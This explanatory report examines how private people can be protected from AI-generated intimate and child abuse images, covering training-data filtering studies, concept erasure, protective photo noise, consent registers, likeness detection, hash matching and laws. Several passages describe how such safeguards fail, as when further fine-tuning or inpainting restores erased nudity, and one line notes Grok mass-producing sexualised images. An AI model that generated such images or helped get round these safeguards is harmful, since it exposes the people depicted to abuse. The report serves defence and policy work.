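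If she does find a suspicious file, the site has to decide whether it depicts her. It could check directly by generating pictures with the add-on and comparing them with her photo. But Mai and colleagues warn that a model made for abuse could produce new intimate images of her, which would repeat the harm she is trying to stop. Asking only for an ordinary portrait would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a model trained on sexual images may produce them unprompted.

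A site can sometimes check a complaint about a model without generating any images. Uploaders often post sample pictures with their models, and staff could compare those with a live recording of the person complaining. If there are no samples, the site could hide the model and ask the uploader to show that the person it depicts had agreed to it. Some false complaints would succeed under this rule, but hiding a harmless model does far less harm to its uploader than leaving an abusive one up does to the person it depicts.

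Requesting removal can still be hard on the person depicted. Ding and Suresh argue that removal systems put the burden on survivors, many of whom are unwilling to report the abuse or lack the money or emotional capacity for a long process. Mai and colleagues call for a way to request removal that doesn't force people to relive what happened.

After deleting a file, the site can block identical copies by comparing file contents. It can't yet reliably recognise altered copies, because fingerprints for models are still at an early stage, as Mai and colleagues found. Other sites would need to run the same check, and the person who made the add-on may still have both the file and her photos.

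## Would removing nudity or people from training data protect everyone?

A site can delete a model of the classmate only if someone finds it. A developer could instead try to build a generator that can't make sexual pictures of anyone, for example by leaving such pictures out of its training data. If this worked, the model would have an identity-independent safeguard, so the developer wouldn't need to know whom to protect. People also wouldn't have to ask for protection, the way they do when a developer removes individuals' photos on request.

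### What a developer could leave out

| Removed from the training data | What the model should lose | Whom this could protect | What other users could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | Nudity and sexual acts | Adults and children | Some art and medical pictures, and adults' sexual pictures of themselves |
| Pictures of children | The ability to draw anyone under eighteen | Children | Family and school scenes |
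| Pictures of people | The ability to draw anyone | Everyone | Every picture with a person in it |

Only removing people from the training data would also stop degrading pictures that aren't sexual, such as the classmate in handcuffs. OpenAI researchers trained a version of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, on data without people and then could not get it to draw a person (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*). The filter seems to have worked, but such a model is far less useful than any current commercial one. It could hardly make even harmless edits to pictures of people, such as giving the classmate a red coat.

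Stable Diffusion 2, released in late 2022, used a narrower filter. Its developers left out pictures from the LAION-5B collection that software had given high scores for explicit content. Other researchers later found that the model could still produce sexually explicit images. Creţu and colleagues note that developers of such filters had worked by rule of thumb, without defining what they wanted to prevent, which makes the failures hard to explain.

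### Why a model can draw what it never saw

A model can draw a purple coat without having seen one. It can learn "purple" from flowers and "coat" from grey coats, and the vectors for both words enter the network together. Similarly, a model that has learned about children and about adult nudity may combine them, even if its training data contained no CSAM.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless concepts in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026). They trained small diffusion models on pictures of people with blond hair and pictures of people wearing glasses. No training picture showed both, but the models could generate blond people with glasses once the training data included enough pictures of each kind.

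Mai and colleagues describe a theory in which a model's ability to combine two concepts depends on the product of its abilities to draw each one. As a simplified example, a model that draws one concept correctly 90% of the time and another 80% of the time would combine them correctly in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of attempts. If a filter cut the first figure to 10%, the combined figure would fall to 8%. A developer who wants to prevent CSAM therefore needs to remove only one of the two concepts from the training data, but has to remove nearly all examples of it.

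Child-safety organisations recommend that developers remove children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations. According to Creţu and colleagues, nobody had tested whether removing children works.

### How many children a filter misses

The researchers began by testing more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children. Some methods searched the captions, some examined the pictures, and some did both. They counted drawings and partial views of a child's body as well as photographs, because a model could learn from those too.

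They used two collections of pictures from the web: CC3M, with 2.3 million available to download, and LAION-Face, with 34.3 million. People had labelled samples of 10,000 and 2,000 pictures. The table gives the method that found the most children in each group.

| Sample and measure | Captions only | Pictures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M: children found | 58.8% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| CC3M: other pictures wrongly flagged | 5.9% | 10.9% | 35.0% |
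| LAION-Face: children found | 67.5% | 86.1% | 92.4% |
| LAION-Face: other pictures wrongly flagged | 7.0% | 7.1% | 13.3% |

A filter that finds 93.9% of children can still miss millions of pictures of them in a large collection. If 7% of two billion pictures showed children, the filter would miss 6.1% of those, or about 8.5 million.

The best method for LAION-Face was also too slow to use, since labelling the whole collection with it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and cost $23,400. The researchers chose a cheaper method that found 87.3% of the children, which left about 519,000 pictures of children in the filtered collection. In the labelled sample, about 60% of the pictures this method flagged showed no child, so it would also discard a lot of harmless material.

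### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch on each collection, with and without the filter, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they tested for pictures of a child wearing glasses instead. The child stood for the concept the filter had removed, and the glasses for the sexual content that remained. More than 1,100 people rated the pictures.

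The researchers measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user would need. Let r be the chance that one attempt produces the wanted picture. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The difficulty is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

where α is the chance of at least one success that the user wants. The study set α at 0.95. If r is 0.70, two attempts give a 91% chance and three give 97%, so the difficulty is 3. If r is 0.23, 11 attempts give 94.4% and 12 give 95.7%, so the difficulty is 12.

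Those two values of r are only examples, but they match the size of the effect. In the podcast with DiResta and colleagues, Redmiles, who worked on the study, says filtering raised the number of prompts needed from three to 12. The filtered CC3M model needed at most 12 attempts and the filtered LAION-Face model at most nine. Even if a filter cut the success rate by two-thirds, a user would therefore need only a few more tries. The filter would have to cut r to 0.3% to raise the number of attempts needed to about 1,000.

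The filter made the children in the pictures look older. Raters judged those from unfiltered models to be about seven or eight years old on average and those from filtered models to be about 15, but a sexual picture of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

Most of the protection disappeared when the researchers trained the filtered models further on pictures of children. The CC3M model then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more than its counterpart. The generated children still looked roughly three years older than those from the unfiltered models.

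The experiment closest to the classmate's situation used personal fine-tunes. The researchers chose three child actors who had become famous after the training data was collected, and checked that the models could not draw them by name. They then fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered models on each child and asked each model for ordinary pictures of the child wearing glasses. Raters' judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of model in how recognisable the children were. With only three children and five raters, the test could have missed a small difference. But the result makes sense, because fine-tuning supplies the face that the filter was meant to keep out.

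### Would a perfect filter be enough?

Better detection might catch the leftover pictures, but further training can still teach a model to draw something missing from its original data. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 on a Pokémon character introduced in November 2022, after the model was trained. The model could not draw the character from its name or from any of 20 descriptions. After further training on pictures of the character, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images.

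The test covered only one cartoon character, but it shows a clear difference between hosted and open-weight models. A perfect filter may stop people who can only type prompts into a hosted model, but it can't stop people who have the weights and can teach the model what the developer left out. The researchers conclude that current child filtering gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none.

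Developers may not need a perfect filter for hosted models. Kale and colleagues treat whether removing 99.9% of the unwanted pictures would be enough as an open question. Verma and colleagues' work suggests that a model may fail to learn a concept if its training data contains too few pictures of it. However, they studied the faces of individual famous people and artists' styles, and a broad category such as children may behave differently.

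### What else the models lost

Filtering out children also removed pictures of things that often appear with them, and the filtered LAION-Face model drew playgrounds less reliably. When prompted for a mother, the filtered models drew women who looked about 9 to 12 years older than those the unfiltered models drew. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they didn't measure this.

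A developer could easily overlook such changes. On a standard measure of picture quality, the filtered models differed significantly from the unfiltered ones in only two of eight comparisons. The researchers also tried filters with fewer false alarms. These fixed some of the problems with LAION-Face but caused new ones with CC3M, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. Larger collections would probably still have enough playgrounds for a model to learn from after filtering, but the remaining pictures could still misrepresent what mothers look like.

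### How far the results apply to adults

Glasses are a limited substitute for nudity. They cover a small part of the face, and most of the test pictures showed clothed people or only faces. A model might be less able to combine nudity with a child than glasses with a child, in which case the study would underestimate the protection. But commercial models train on far more data and may combine concepts better. Creţu and colleagues say they can't check how well glasses stand in for nudity.

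The numbers apply even less directly to adult NCII. If the classmate is 19, removing children from the data does not protect her. Developers can't remove adults without making the model nearly useless, so they would have to filter out sexual images, which this study did not test. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define. A filter built on existing nudity detectors would also leave many sexual images in the data because the detectors miss them.

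The finding about further training is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how people can change a model rather than what glasses look like. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a history that fits this finding. Early misuse of the first Stable Diffusion models for NCII mostly targeted celebrities. Software for making personal fine-tunes then let people add the face of anyone with a few photos online. The base model already supplied the nudity, which someone would also have had to add if the developer had kept it out.

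### Erasing nudity after training

Retraining a large model on filtered data is expensive, so many researchers try to remove nudity from a finished one. They can use the same methods that erase a film star's name, such as ESD and UCE, with "nudity" as the target. Nudity is a much better target than a name for protecting the classmate, because the model has learned what nudity is but not the classmate's name, and abusers need the model to produce nudity whoever the victim is.

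Researchers usually test an edited model by running a nudity detector on the images it generates from a set of prompts. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports that the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced 209 detections of exposed body parts on a common set of 4,703 prompts. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measures success as the percentage drop in such detections, so a fall from 209 to 21 would score 90%. But even if each of the 209 detections came from a different prompt, more than 95% of the prompts produced none before any edit, so few of them can reveal a weak edit.

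Testing each prompt with a single picture can also mislead, because different starting noise produces a different picture. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) retests prompts that looked safe after one attempt, using 20 other noise patterns for each, which is a much harder test. If an edited model still produces nudity in 5% of attempts, one attempt will look safe 95% of the time. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

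Stronger edits tend to do more damage. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) reports that some competing methods distorted large areas of their pictures. The paper claims that its own method better balances removing nudity with preserving everything else, and that it took 546 seconds, compared with 2,557 for ESD. The few-step study compared methods at several strengths and also reports a better balance than its competitors, but its results still involve a trade-off. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* focuses on harmless things that often appear alongside the erased concept. One of its test prompts asks for an austere portrait of a person, which an edit aimed at nudity should not affect.

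Pham and colleagues, who used varied prompts to erase celebrities, applied the same approach to nudity. They report that it kept nudity from returning in tests where the keyword-based methods failed. This is encouraging, but they tested their own method, and nobody can try every possible prompt.

For the classmate, how the model handles an uploaded photo matters more than how it handles text prompts. Mai and colleagues cite research in which inpainting brought back nudity that a model had supposedly unlearned. A developer who tests only text prompts could therefore declare an editor safe when it can still undress someone in a photo.

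### Can a model resist further training?

Erasure has the same weakness as filtering once people have the weights. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested models from which researchers had erased everyday objects with ESD or UCE. After a little more training, the models could draw those objects in high quality again. The paper concludes that the edits had often blocked access to a concept without removing the model's ability to draw it. The paper didn't test nudity, but the same explanation would apply.

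Further training may bring back an erased concept even if it doesn't involve that concept. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a study in which training on arbitrary other concepts revived erased content for every erasure method the researchers examined. Someone who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose could therefore undo its protection by accident. The paper proposes a defence against this.

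Other researchers want to make the harmful training fail. *GIFT* (2025) proposes "immunizing" diffusion models against malicious fine-tuning while keeping safe concepts intact. Kale and colleagues describe "self-destructing" models, which get worse when someone trains them for a forbidden task. They note that few methods deal with LoRAs, and hardly any would block training on two concepts together, such as children and adult sexual content, while allowing each separately. They also note that many methods require the developer to train on the forbidden material, which is illegal for CSAM.

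Training a model on ten clothed photos of the classmate looks the same whether the user wants a birthday card or an abusive picture. The developer of a general model would want to allow the birthday card, so a method to protect her couldn't reject her face. It would have to prevent the model from learning nudity, or from combining nudity with a new face.

Creţu and colleagues suggest a standard for open-weight models under which adapting one for abuse would take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. Existing adaptation methods take less than an hour. Redmiles said in July 2026 that none of the research on tamper resistance was ready for deployment and that her group had not seen any platform using it.

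### Is partial protection worth the cost?

On a hosted service, a small increase in difficulty can be useful because each attempt also has to get past the provider's other checks. Suppose an output filter misses 5% of abusive pictures. If the model produces the wanted picture in 70% of attempts, only 3.5% of attempts produce it and get past the filter, so a user would need 85 attempts for a 95% chance of success. If filtering the training data cuts 70% to 23%, the user would need 259. This suggests that the provider would have about three times as many chances to notice the user and close the account, though the calculation uses the earlier example figures and assumes that the two safeguards fail independently.

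Filtering the training data of a hosted model can make it worse for every user, including people who only want a picture of a playground. A provider can adjust an output filter in a day, but restoring a concept to a model may require more training. Creţu and colleagues also doubt that small barriers will deter people who seek CSAM, since these people already take considerable risks and may have plenty of time. Filtering out adult nudity looks more worthwhile, because a general-purpose service that already refuses sexual images loses little if its model gets worse at them, provided that the model still makes ordinary pictures of people just as well.

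Kamachee and colleagues argue that making misuse harder reduces harm even when it can't prevent every case. They compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers, filtered explicit images from its training data and checked prompts and results. The researchers know of no evidence that people used it to make NCII of particular individuals on a large scale. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on poorly filtered web data and released its weights with a safety filter that users could switch off. People soon built abusive tools from it. The comparison supports the use of safeguards in general, but it can't show how much the training data mattered, because the companies also differed in how they released their models and what other safeguards they used.

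A stronger argument for filtering the training data of open-weight models is that abuse seems to depend on a few of them. Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten families of open-weight video models on Reddit forums. Two families accounted for 86% of the results on explicit-content forums, compared with 40% on general ones. If a few models supply most of the material, their developers' decisions could have a large effect. But the count covers all explicit content, not just abuse, and users might move to the next-best model if a developer filtered its data.

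Once one person has used further training to put nudity back into a model and shared the file, everyone else can also download it. The operators of nudification websites have a financial reason to do this work, and their customers never see it. Filtering an open-weight model would therefore do little to protect the classmate from someone who uses such a website. It could help against someone who downloads the original model and lacks the patience to look for an altered one. Mai and colleagues cite crime-prevention research suggesting that people offend less when offending takes more effort, but nobody has measured how many would give up in this case.

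## Can people protect their own photos or register their own faces?

Filters and changes to training data depend on the companies that build or run image models. The classmate herself can alter her photos before posting them, register her face with a platform, or report an abusive picture to a service that looks for copies. These steps rely on her face or photos instead of her name, so they can work even if no model has learned what she looks like.

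### Adding protective noise to a photo

In 2023, two research teams proposed adding noise to photos that people would barely see but that would disrupt an image model. Hadi Salman and colleagues aimed PhotoGuard at image editors, while Thanh Van Le and colleagues aimed Anti-DreamBooth at personal fine-tunes. (DreamBooth is a common method for making them.)

One version of PhotoGuard targets the encoder that turns an uploaded photo into a grid of numbers. Let x be the photo, δ the noise, E the encoder and z the grid for an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey square. A program searches for the δ that minimises

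‖E(x + δ) − z‖²

without changing any pixel value by more than a small limit. If the values run from 0 to 255 and the limit is 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The classmate's friends would still recognise her in the photo, but the editor would receive numbers close to those for a grey square. If someone asked it to change her coat, it would have little information about her face to carry over.

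Anti-DreamBooth has a harder task, because its noise has to affect a model during training. Let θ(δ) be the model's weights after someone fine-tunes it on the noisy photos, and let L be its error on clean photos of the same person. The method looks for the δ that maximises

L(θ(δ), x)

again within a limit on visible change. If it succeeds, a fine-tune made from the classmate's protected photos will draw her badly.

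Both methods calculate the noise using particular models. A newer editor may have a different encoder, which could still extract an accurate description of her face from the same noisy photo. She can't update copies that other people have already saved, so her protection tends to weaken as models change. Qiwei and colleagues want more research on such defences but acknowledge that a model update or routine processing of the photo can defeat them.

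Qiwei and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Hönig and colleagues, which found that none of the tools it tested, including Anti-DreamBooth, reliably protected artists from models imitating their style. The test used artworks, so it doesn't show how often the noise these tools add would fail to protect the classmate's photos. Qiwei and colleagues also point to methods from 2025 and 2026 that make the noise harder to remove or add it with much less computation. Those results come from the methods' developers, and independent tests on current image editors would be more convincing.

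Even fairly reliable noise would leave her exposed. Suppose she protects all 20 of her public photos and the noise works on 90% of photos. If the failures are independent, the chance that it works on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and an abuser needs only one failure. Photos she posted earlier have no noise, and neither do the ones her friends or school put online, such as yearbook photos.

Qiwei and colleagues reply that an imperfect defence can still be useful, because it may add enough trouble to deter casual abusers, such as teenagers and former partners, who don't know how to defeat it. This is plausible for someone who runs an ordinary editing program at home, but less so for nudification websites, whose operators could find a way around the noise once for all their customers.

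Companies could protect photos on users' behalf. Salman and colleagues argued in 2023 that model developers should support the protection so that it wouldn't depend on individual users. A social network could also add noise to every photo at upload, which would cover people who have never heard of PhotoGuard. But a developer willing to cooperate can refuse sexualised edits of anyone, which needs no noise and still lets the classmate edit her own photos. Noise is most needed against operators who don't cooperate, and they have the strongest reason to defeat it.

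### Asking before using a face

OpenAI's launch rules for Sora forbade videos of real people who had not agreed, so people didn't have to protect their own photos. They gave permission by registering their faces through the cameo feature. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), users had to follow a series of instructions to prove their identity, which made it harder to register someone else. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) adds that they could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete every video that included them, even other users' drafts.

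Someone who agrees to appear in a friend's video hasn't agreed to everything the friend might make. 9to5Mac reported in October 2025 that people who shared a cameo initially had almost no control over what others did with it. OpenAI then added controls, and by March 2026 users could choose a stricter setting that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

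That month, OpenAI also described a looser rule for photos. Users could upload pictures of friends and family and turn them into videos after declaring that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI said these videos had stricter guardrails than cameos, especially if a photo showed a child, but it described no way for the person in the photo to confirm the consent or see the result. Less than six months after launch, the classmate's protection now depended partly on the uploader's honesty.

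OpenAI published those rules on 23 March and announced the next day that it would close the Sora app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) also describes growing concern about non-consensual images and deepfakes. The reported reasons were commercial, so the closure is not evidence that the consent system failed.

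The Sora app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said that outside developers would lose access on 24 September and that the company would permanently delete users' Sora data. People who had registered their faces could not transfer the arrangement to another company's generator. In October, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) described reported talks about letting a film start-up use and customise the model. It isn't known whether the start-up would keep the consent rules.

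Meta chose the opposite default in July 2026. Its new generator, Muse Image, let users mention a public Instagram account in a prompt and get pictures based on that account's photos. Khaleej Times' *Meta removes AI feature Muse on Instagram after days of backlash* (2026) reports that Meta automatically included everyone with a public account. Arora's *Meta removes controversial AI image feature from Instagram days after launch* (2026) adds that Meta excluded private accounts and users under eighteen. Instagram didn't tell people when someone generated a picture from their account.

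An adult classmate with a public account would have had to hear about the feature and then turn it off. If she had no account, she might still have appeared in photos on a friend's account, and only the friend could have changed that account's setting.

Meta announced the feature on Tuesday, 7 July, and withdrew it that Friday. In a statement quoted by Khaleej Times, it said the feature had "missed the mark". PetaPixel's *Meta Removes AI Image Generation Feature That Used Public Instagram Posts* (2026) quotes another version, in which Meta said people had found it "confusing". Meta did not concede in either statement that it should have asked people first.

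Thousands of users had complained by then. Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents many film stars, had also objected, as had the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, which called for consent before use. Meta didn't say which objections mattered most. Private people benefited from the withdrawal as much as actors did, but they might have waited longer for it without prominent allies.

### YouTube's search for registered faces

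YouTube looks for registered faces in videos that people have already uploaded. Its *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* compares the tool to Content ID, the company's system for finding copyrighted material. The tool can't stop someone from making a fake, but it may alert the person depicted that one exists.

YouTube gave famous people access to its likeness detection tool first. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) traces the tool from a partnership with CAA, announced in December 2024, through tests with top video creators in 2025 to a pilot for politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026. In April, YouTube admitted celebrities even if they had no channel, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection Access to Celebs, Talent Agencies*. It began opening the tool to other adults only in May. Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you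 catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reports that YouTube would treat almost any eligible user as a creator, so an adult classmate could probably register by opening a channel, if the tool is available in her country.

She would have to give YouTube a government ID and a short video of her face. The company uses the video to make a template, a numerical description of her face. The system then scans each new video once, but Rijo notes that it doesn't scan older ones, so it would miss a fake posted the day before she registered.

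When the system finds a possible match, the classmate has to review the video and decide whether to request its removal. YouTube can refuse, for example if it considers the video parody. Since August 2026, she may also be able to make a claim that blocks the video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on grounds such as consent, satire, public interest or the absence of AI alteration. Labelling the video as AI-generated is not a defence, because a label doesn't give permission to use her likeness.

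In September, YouTube added voice matching. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes it as an extra layer meant to make matches more accurate. Voice matching would not help with a silent video or a still picture.

The systems differ most in how they treat someone who has never heard of them. The table assumes that the classmate is an adult.

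| System | If she does nothing | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sora's launch rules | Others may not make videos of her | Register and choose who may use her face |
| Sora's photo uploads from March 2026 | A user can declare that she consented | Report a video if she finds it |
| Meta's Instagram feature | Others can use her photos if her account is public | Turn the setting off or make the account private |
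| YouTube's likeness detection | YouTube doesn't search for her face | Register, then review the matches |

### When a stranger's face matches

Likeness matching compares face embeddings. Let u be the vector for a registered face and v the vector for a face in an upload. The software reports a match if

cos(u, v) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the platform chooses. Raising τ reduces the number of strangers who match by mistake, but it also makes the software miss more pictures of the right person.

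Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That sounds very accurate, but a platform with one million registered faces has to make one million comparisons for each new face. If the errors are independent, a picture of someone who isn't registered has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

of matching at least one registered person.

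| Registered faces | Chance that a stranger's picture has a false match |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% |

YouTube admitted 5,000 creators in October 2025, according to TheWrap. A system that seldom makes mistakes with a group of that size would make them constantly at the same error rate if everyone registered. To bring the chance of a picture having a false match down to 1% with one million registered faces, the platform would need an error rate of about one in 100 million per comparison. Errors are not independent, because some people have many lookalikes, so false matches would cluster on certain faces. Fewer pictures would have a false match, but the average number per picture would stay the same.

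For the classmate, the number of uploads matters more than the number of registered people. If the platform receives one million pictures of strangers a day, she will get about one false alert a day. Across all registered people, the platform will produce a million false alerts a day, far too many for its staff to check.

A platform could reduce false alerts by searching only pictures that a nudity detector has flagged. If the detector flags one picture in 1,000, she will get a false alert about once every three years, and the platform will have 1,000 a day to deal with. But each false alert could show her a stranger's intimate picture, so trained staff would have to check the matches before she saw them. The search would also miss any picture of her that the detector failed to flag.

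Checking a complaint is much easier because the platform can compare the reported picture with the classmate's face alone. The chance of a false match is then one in a million instead of 63%.

The one-in-a-million rate is only an example, and a rate measured on ordinary photographs may not hold for generated faces. Human reviewers have disputed some of the matches that software found between synthetic and real faces. Mai and colleagues also cite a study in which people's judgements of identity differed from computed similarity scores, although the study didn't use pictures from modern image generators.

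Software that compares face embeddings may match two women whose friends would never confuse them, or miss a picture that the person's friends would recognise at once. Its similarity scores fit human judgement less well for women and for Black and Asian people, so a platform that tested its matching threshold mainly on white men could protect everyone else less well without noticing.

A picture can also identify the classmate without showing her face, but YouTube's visual search looks only for faces. Mai and colleagues note that forensic investigators identify people by tattoos, skin marks and the patterns of knuckles and veins. These features may survive when someone edits a real photo, but it is unclear how reliable they are in synthetic pictures.

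A match also does not prove abuse. YouTube warns on its help page that the tool may show people real footage of themselves, such as clips from their own videos that other channels have reposted.

### Finding copies of a known picture

If the classmate has a copy of an abusive picture, she can have platforms look for that picture instead of her face. The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII for adults. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs Take It Down for pictures of people who were under eighteen at the time. Both services compute a hash of the picture on her device and share the hash with participating platforms, so she doesn't have to send the picture to anyone.

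To make a simple perceptual hash, a program shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 digits. A platform does the same for each upload and counts how many digits differ from the reported hash. A slightly smaller copy might differ in two digits, while an unrelated picture with random digits would differ in about 32. If the platform counts up to six differences as a match, it finds the copy and ignores the unrelated picture. Real services use more elaborate hashes.

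Because hashes are precise, the hash of one picture of the classmate won't match another that an abuser generates with a new pose and background. The classmate can't hash and report the new picture until she has a copy, even if friends have told her about it, and by then others may have seen it.

Submitting hashes of ordinary photos in advance would not solve the problem of sexualised edits, because an edit may differ too much from the original to match. If a platform loosened its matching threshold enough to catch the edit, it could also block the original photo and unrelated pictures with a similar layout. Hash matching works best after the first report, when it can spare the person depicted from reporting the same picture again on each participating platform. It can't find copies on services that don't take part, and platforms generally can't scan end-to-end encrypted chats.

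Mai and colleagues report that a US law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, now requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies of a reported picture. This law is separate from the hashing service. Even if a platform fully complied, its search would not find a newly generated picture of the same woman.

### What registration asks of people at risk

A face register large enough to protect private people would hold biometric data on millions of potential victims. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* reports privacy advocates' warning that YouTube's tool could make it normal to hand such data to large platforms. YouTube stores a user's face template, face video and legal name for up to three years after she last signs in, and deletes them if she turns the tool off. If the data leaked, she couldn't change her face as she could a password.

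Asking for less data would create another danger. Someone who registered the classmate's face as his own could use the tool's alerts about videos of her to follow her. YouTube says it requires an ID and a face video to prevent fraud and abuse. The people most afraid of a leak, such as a woman hiding from a former partner, therefore have to give the platform both.

Hashing on the user's device answers much of this objection for known pictures, because the hash is of little use for finding other pictures of her. On-device processing would help less with faces. A phone could compute the classmate's template without uploading the video, but anyone who obtained the template and compatible software could still look for her in other photos.

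To find registered faces, YouTube scans every face in a new video, including those of children and others who never registered. YouTube says it can't identify people whose faces don't match and immediately discards their data. This limits the loss of privacy but also leaves those people unprotected. No one under eighteen can register, so a 16-year-old could not do so even if sexual deepfakes were circulating at her school.

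People who do register have to look through the matches, which may mean seeing humiliating pictures of themselves, and file a request for each video they want removed. They may also have to repeat the process on every platform that offers such a tool. Qiwei and colleagues criticise enforcement in general for leaving victims to discover the abuse. For someone who already suspects that fakes exist, reviewing likely matches may still be better than searching by hand.

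Making consent the default would remove much of this burden. Suppose an image editor blocked edits to any photo of a real-looking person unless that person had registered and given the user permission. The software would only need to compare the face in the photo with the few people who had done so. With five such people and an error rate of one in a million per comparison, it would wrongly accept a stranger's photo about five times in a million. The classmate would be safe from edits on that service without registering, and the provider would hold data only on people who wanted to appear in pictures.

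If a provider applied this rule to every edit, it would also block harmless changes to most holiday photos. OpenAI's move from cameos to uploaded family photos suggests that pressure to relax the rule can be strong. A provider might therefore apply it only to sexual pictures, where far fewer users would notice the restriction.

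## Does the law protect private people where name lists do not?

A provider that refuses to generate sexual pictures of people who haven't consented can drop that rule at any time, unless a law requires it. How much a law helps the classmate depends largely on whether it protects the commercial value of her face or protects her from abuse.

### Publicity rights and intimate-image laws

Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and appearance. If a perfume company puts an actor's face in an advertisement without permission, the actor can sue for the value of that use. Private people have sued too. In 1902, New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a company had printed on advertisements for flour. The state passed a law against such uses the next year, but it covers only advertising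 and trade. A boy who makes a fake nude from the classmate's photo and shows it to his friends isn't selling anything, and her likeness has almost no market value.

Intimate-image laws can protect a classmate as well as a film star. They generally apply if a picture shows an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent, regardless of how much the person's likeness is worth.

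Some proposals combine the two ideas. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025 but not yet law, would give everyone a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. People could license this right and leave it to their heirs. The classmate would have it too, but licensing and inheritance matter mostly to performers. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a similar right for everyone as part of copyright law, to take effect on 31 March 2026. The Danish proposal covered sharing realistic imitations, so it would not have stopped someone from making one and keeping it.

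The DEFIANCE Act, which is closer to intimate-image law, would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue anyone who shared them or made them intending to share them, without showing commercial loss. The US Senate passed it in January 2026, leaving the decision to the House of Representatives. Even if it becomes law, the classmate would have to find out who made the picture and pay for a lawsuit.

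### What the laws reach

The table compares the main rules for generated intimate pictures of adults.

| Law | Creating a picture | Possessing it | Sharing it | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not covered | Not covered | A crime, and platforms must remove reported pictures within 48 hours | Not covered |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Services may not make one for a user | Not covered | Not covered | Services may not offer nudification |
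| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A crime to create one or ask for one | Not covered | Left to an earlier law | Not covered |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Left to the 2025 Act | Not covered | Left to an earlier law | A crime to make or supply a nudification tool |
| EU ban | Forbidden for those the law calls deployers | Not covered | Left to other laws | Forbidden if made for abuse or lacking adequate safeguards |

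Suppose a boy makes a sexual picture of the classmate, who is 19, and keeps it on his phone. He has not broken the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because he has not published anything. In England and Wales, making the picture without her consent is already a crime, even if he never meant to share it. Asking someone else to make it is also a crime, so the law covers forum users who post a photo and request such a picture.

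Laws against tools that generate intimate images can apply before anyone has chosen a victim. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance, published in October, on the new UK offences of making or supplying such tools. Police could use these offences against the supplier of a nudification program without first identifying every woman in its customers' fake nudes.

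Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, explain that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to remove illegal content once they know about it. The largest platforms must also assess risks before they launch new features. But the DSA doesn't cover a standalone nudification app. From 2027, a separate directive will require every member state to criminalise producing sexual fakes and then making them "accessible to the public". A picture that stays on one phone would fall outside that wording, and one sent to a small group chat might too.

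### What the EU ban covers

The EU added a ban on some AI tools to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, after Grok mass-produced sexualised images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids companies to offer, and deployers to use, certain AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material. Both rules have applied since 2 December 2026.

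The consent must be explicit and concern the particular picture or edit. If the classmate once let someone photograph her naked, that agreement doesn't permit the person to generate new pictures of her.
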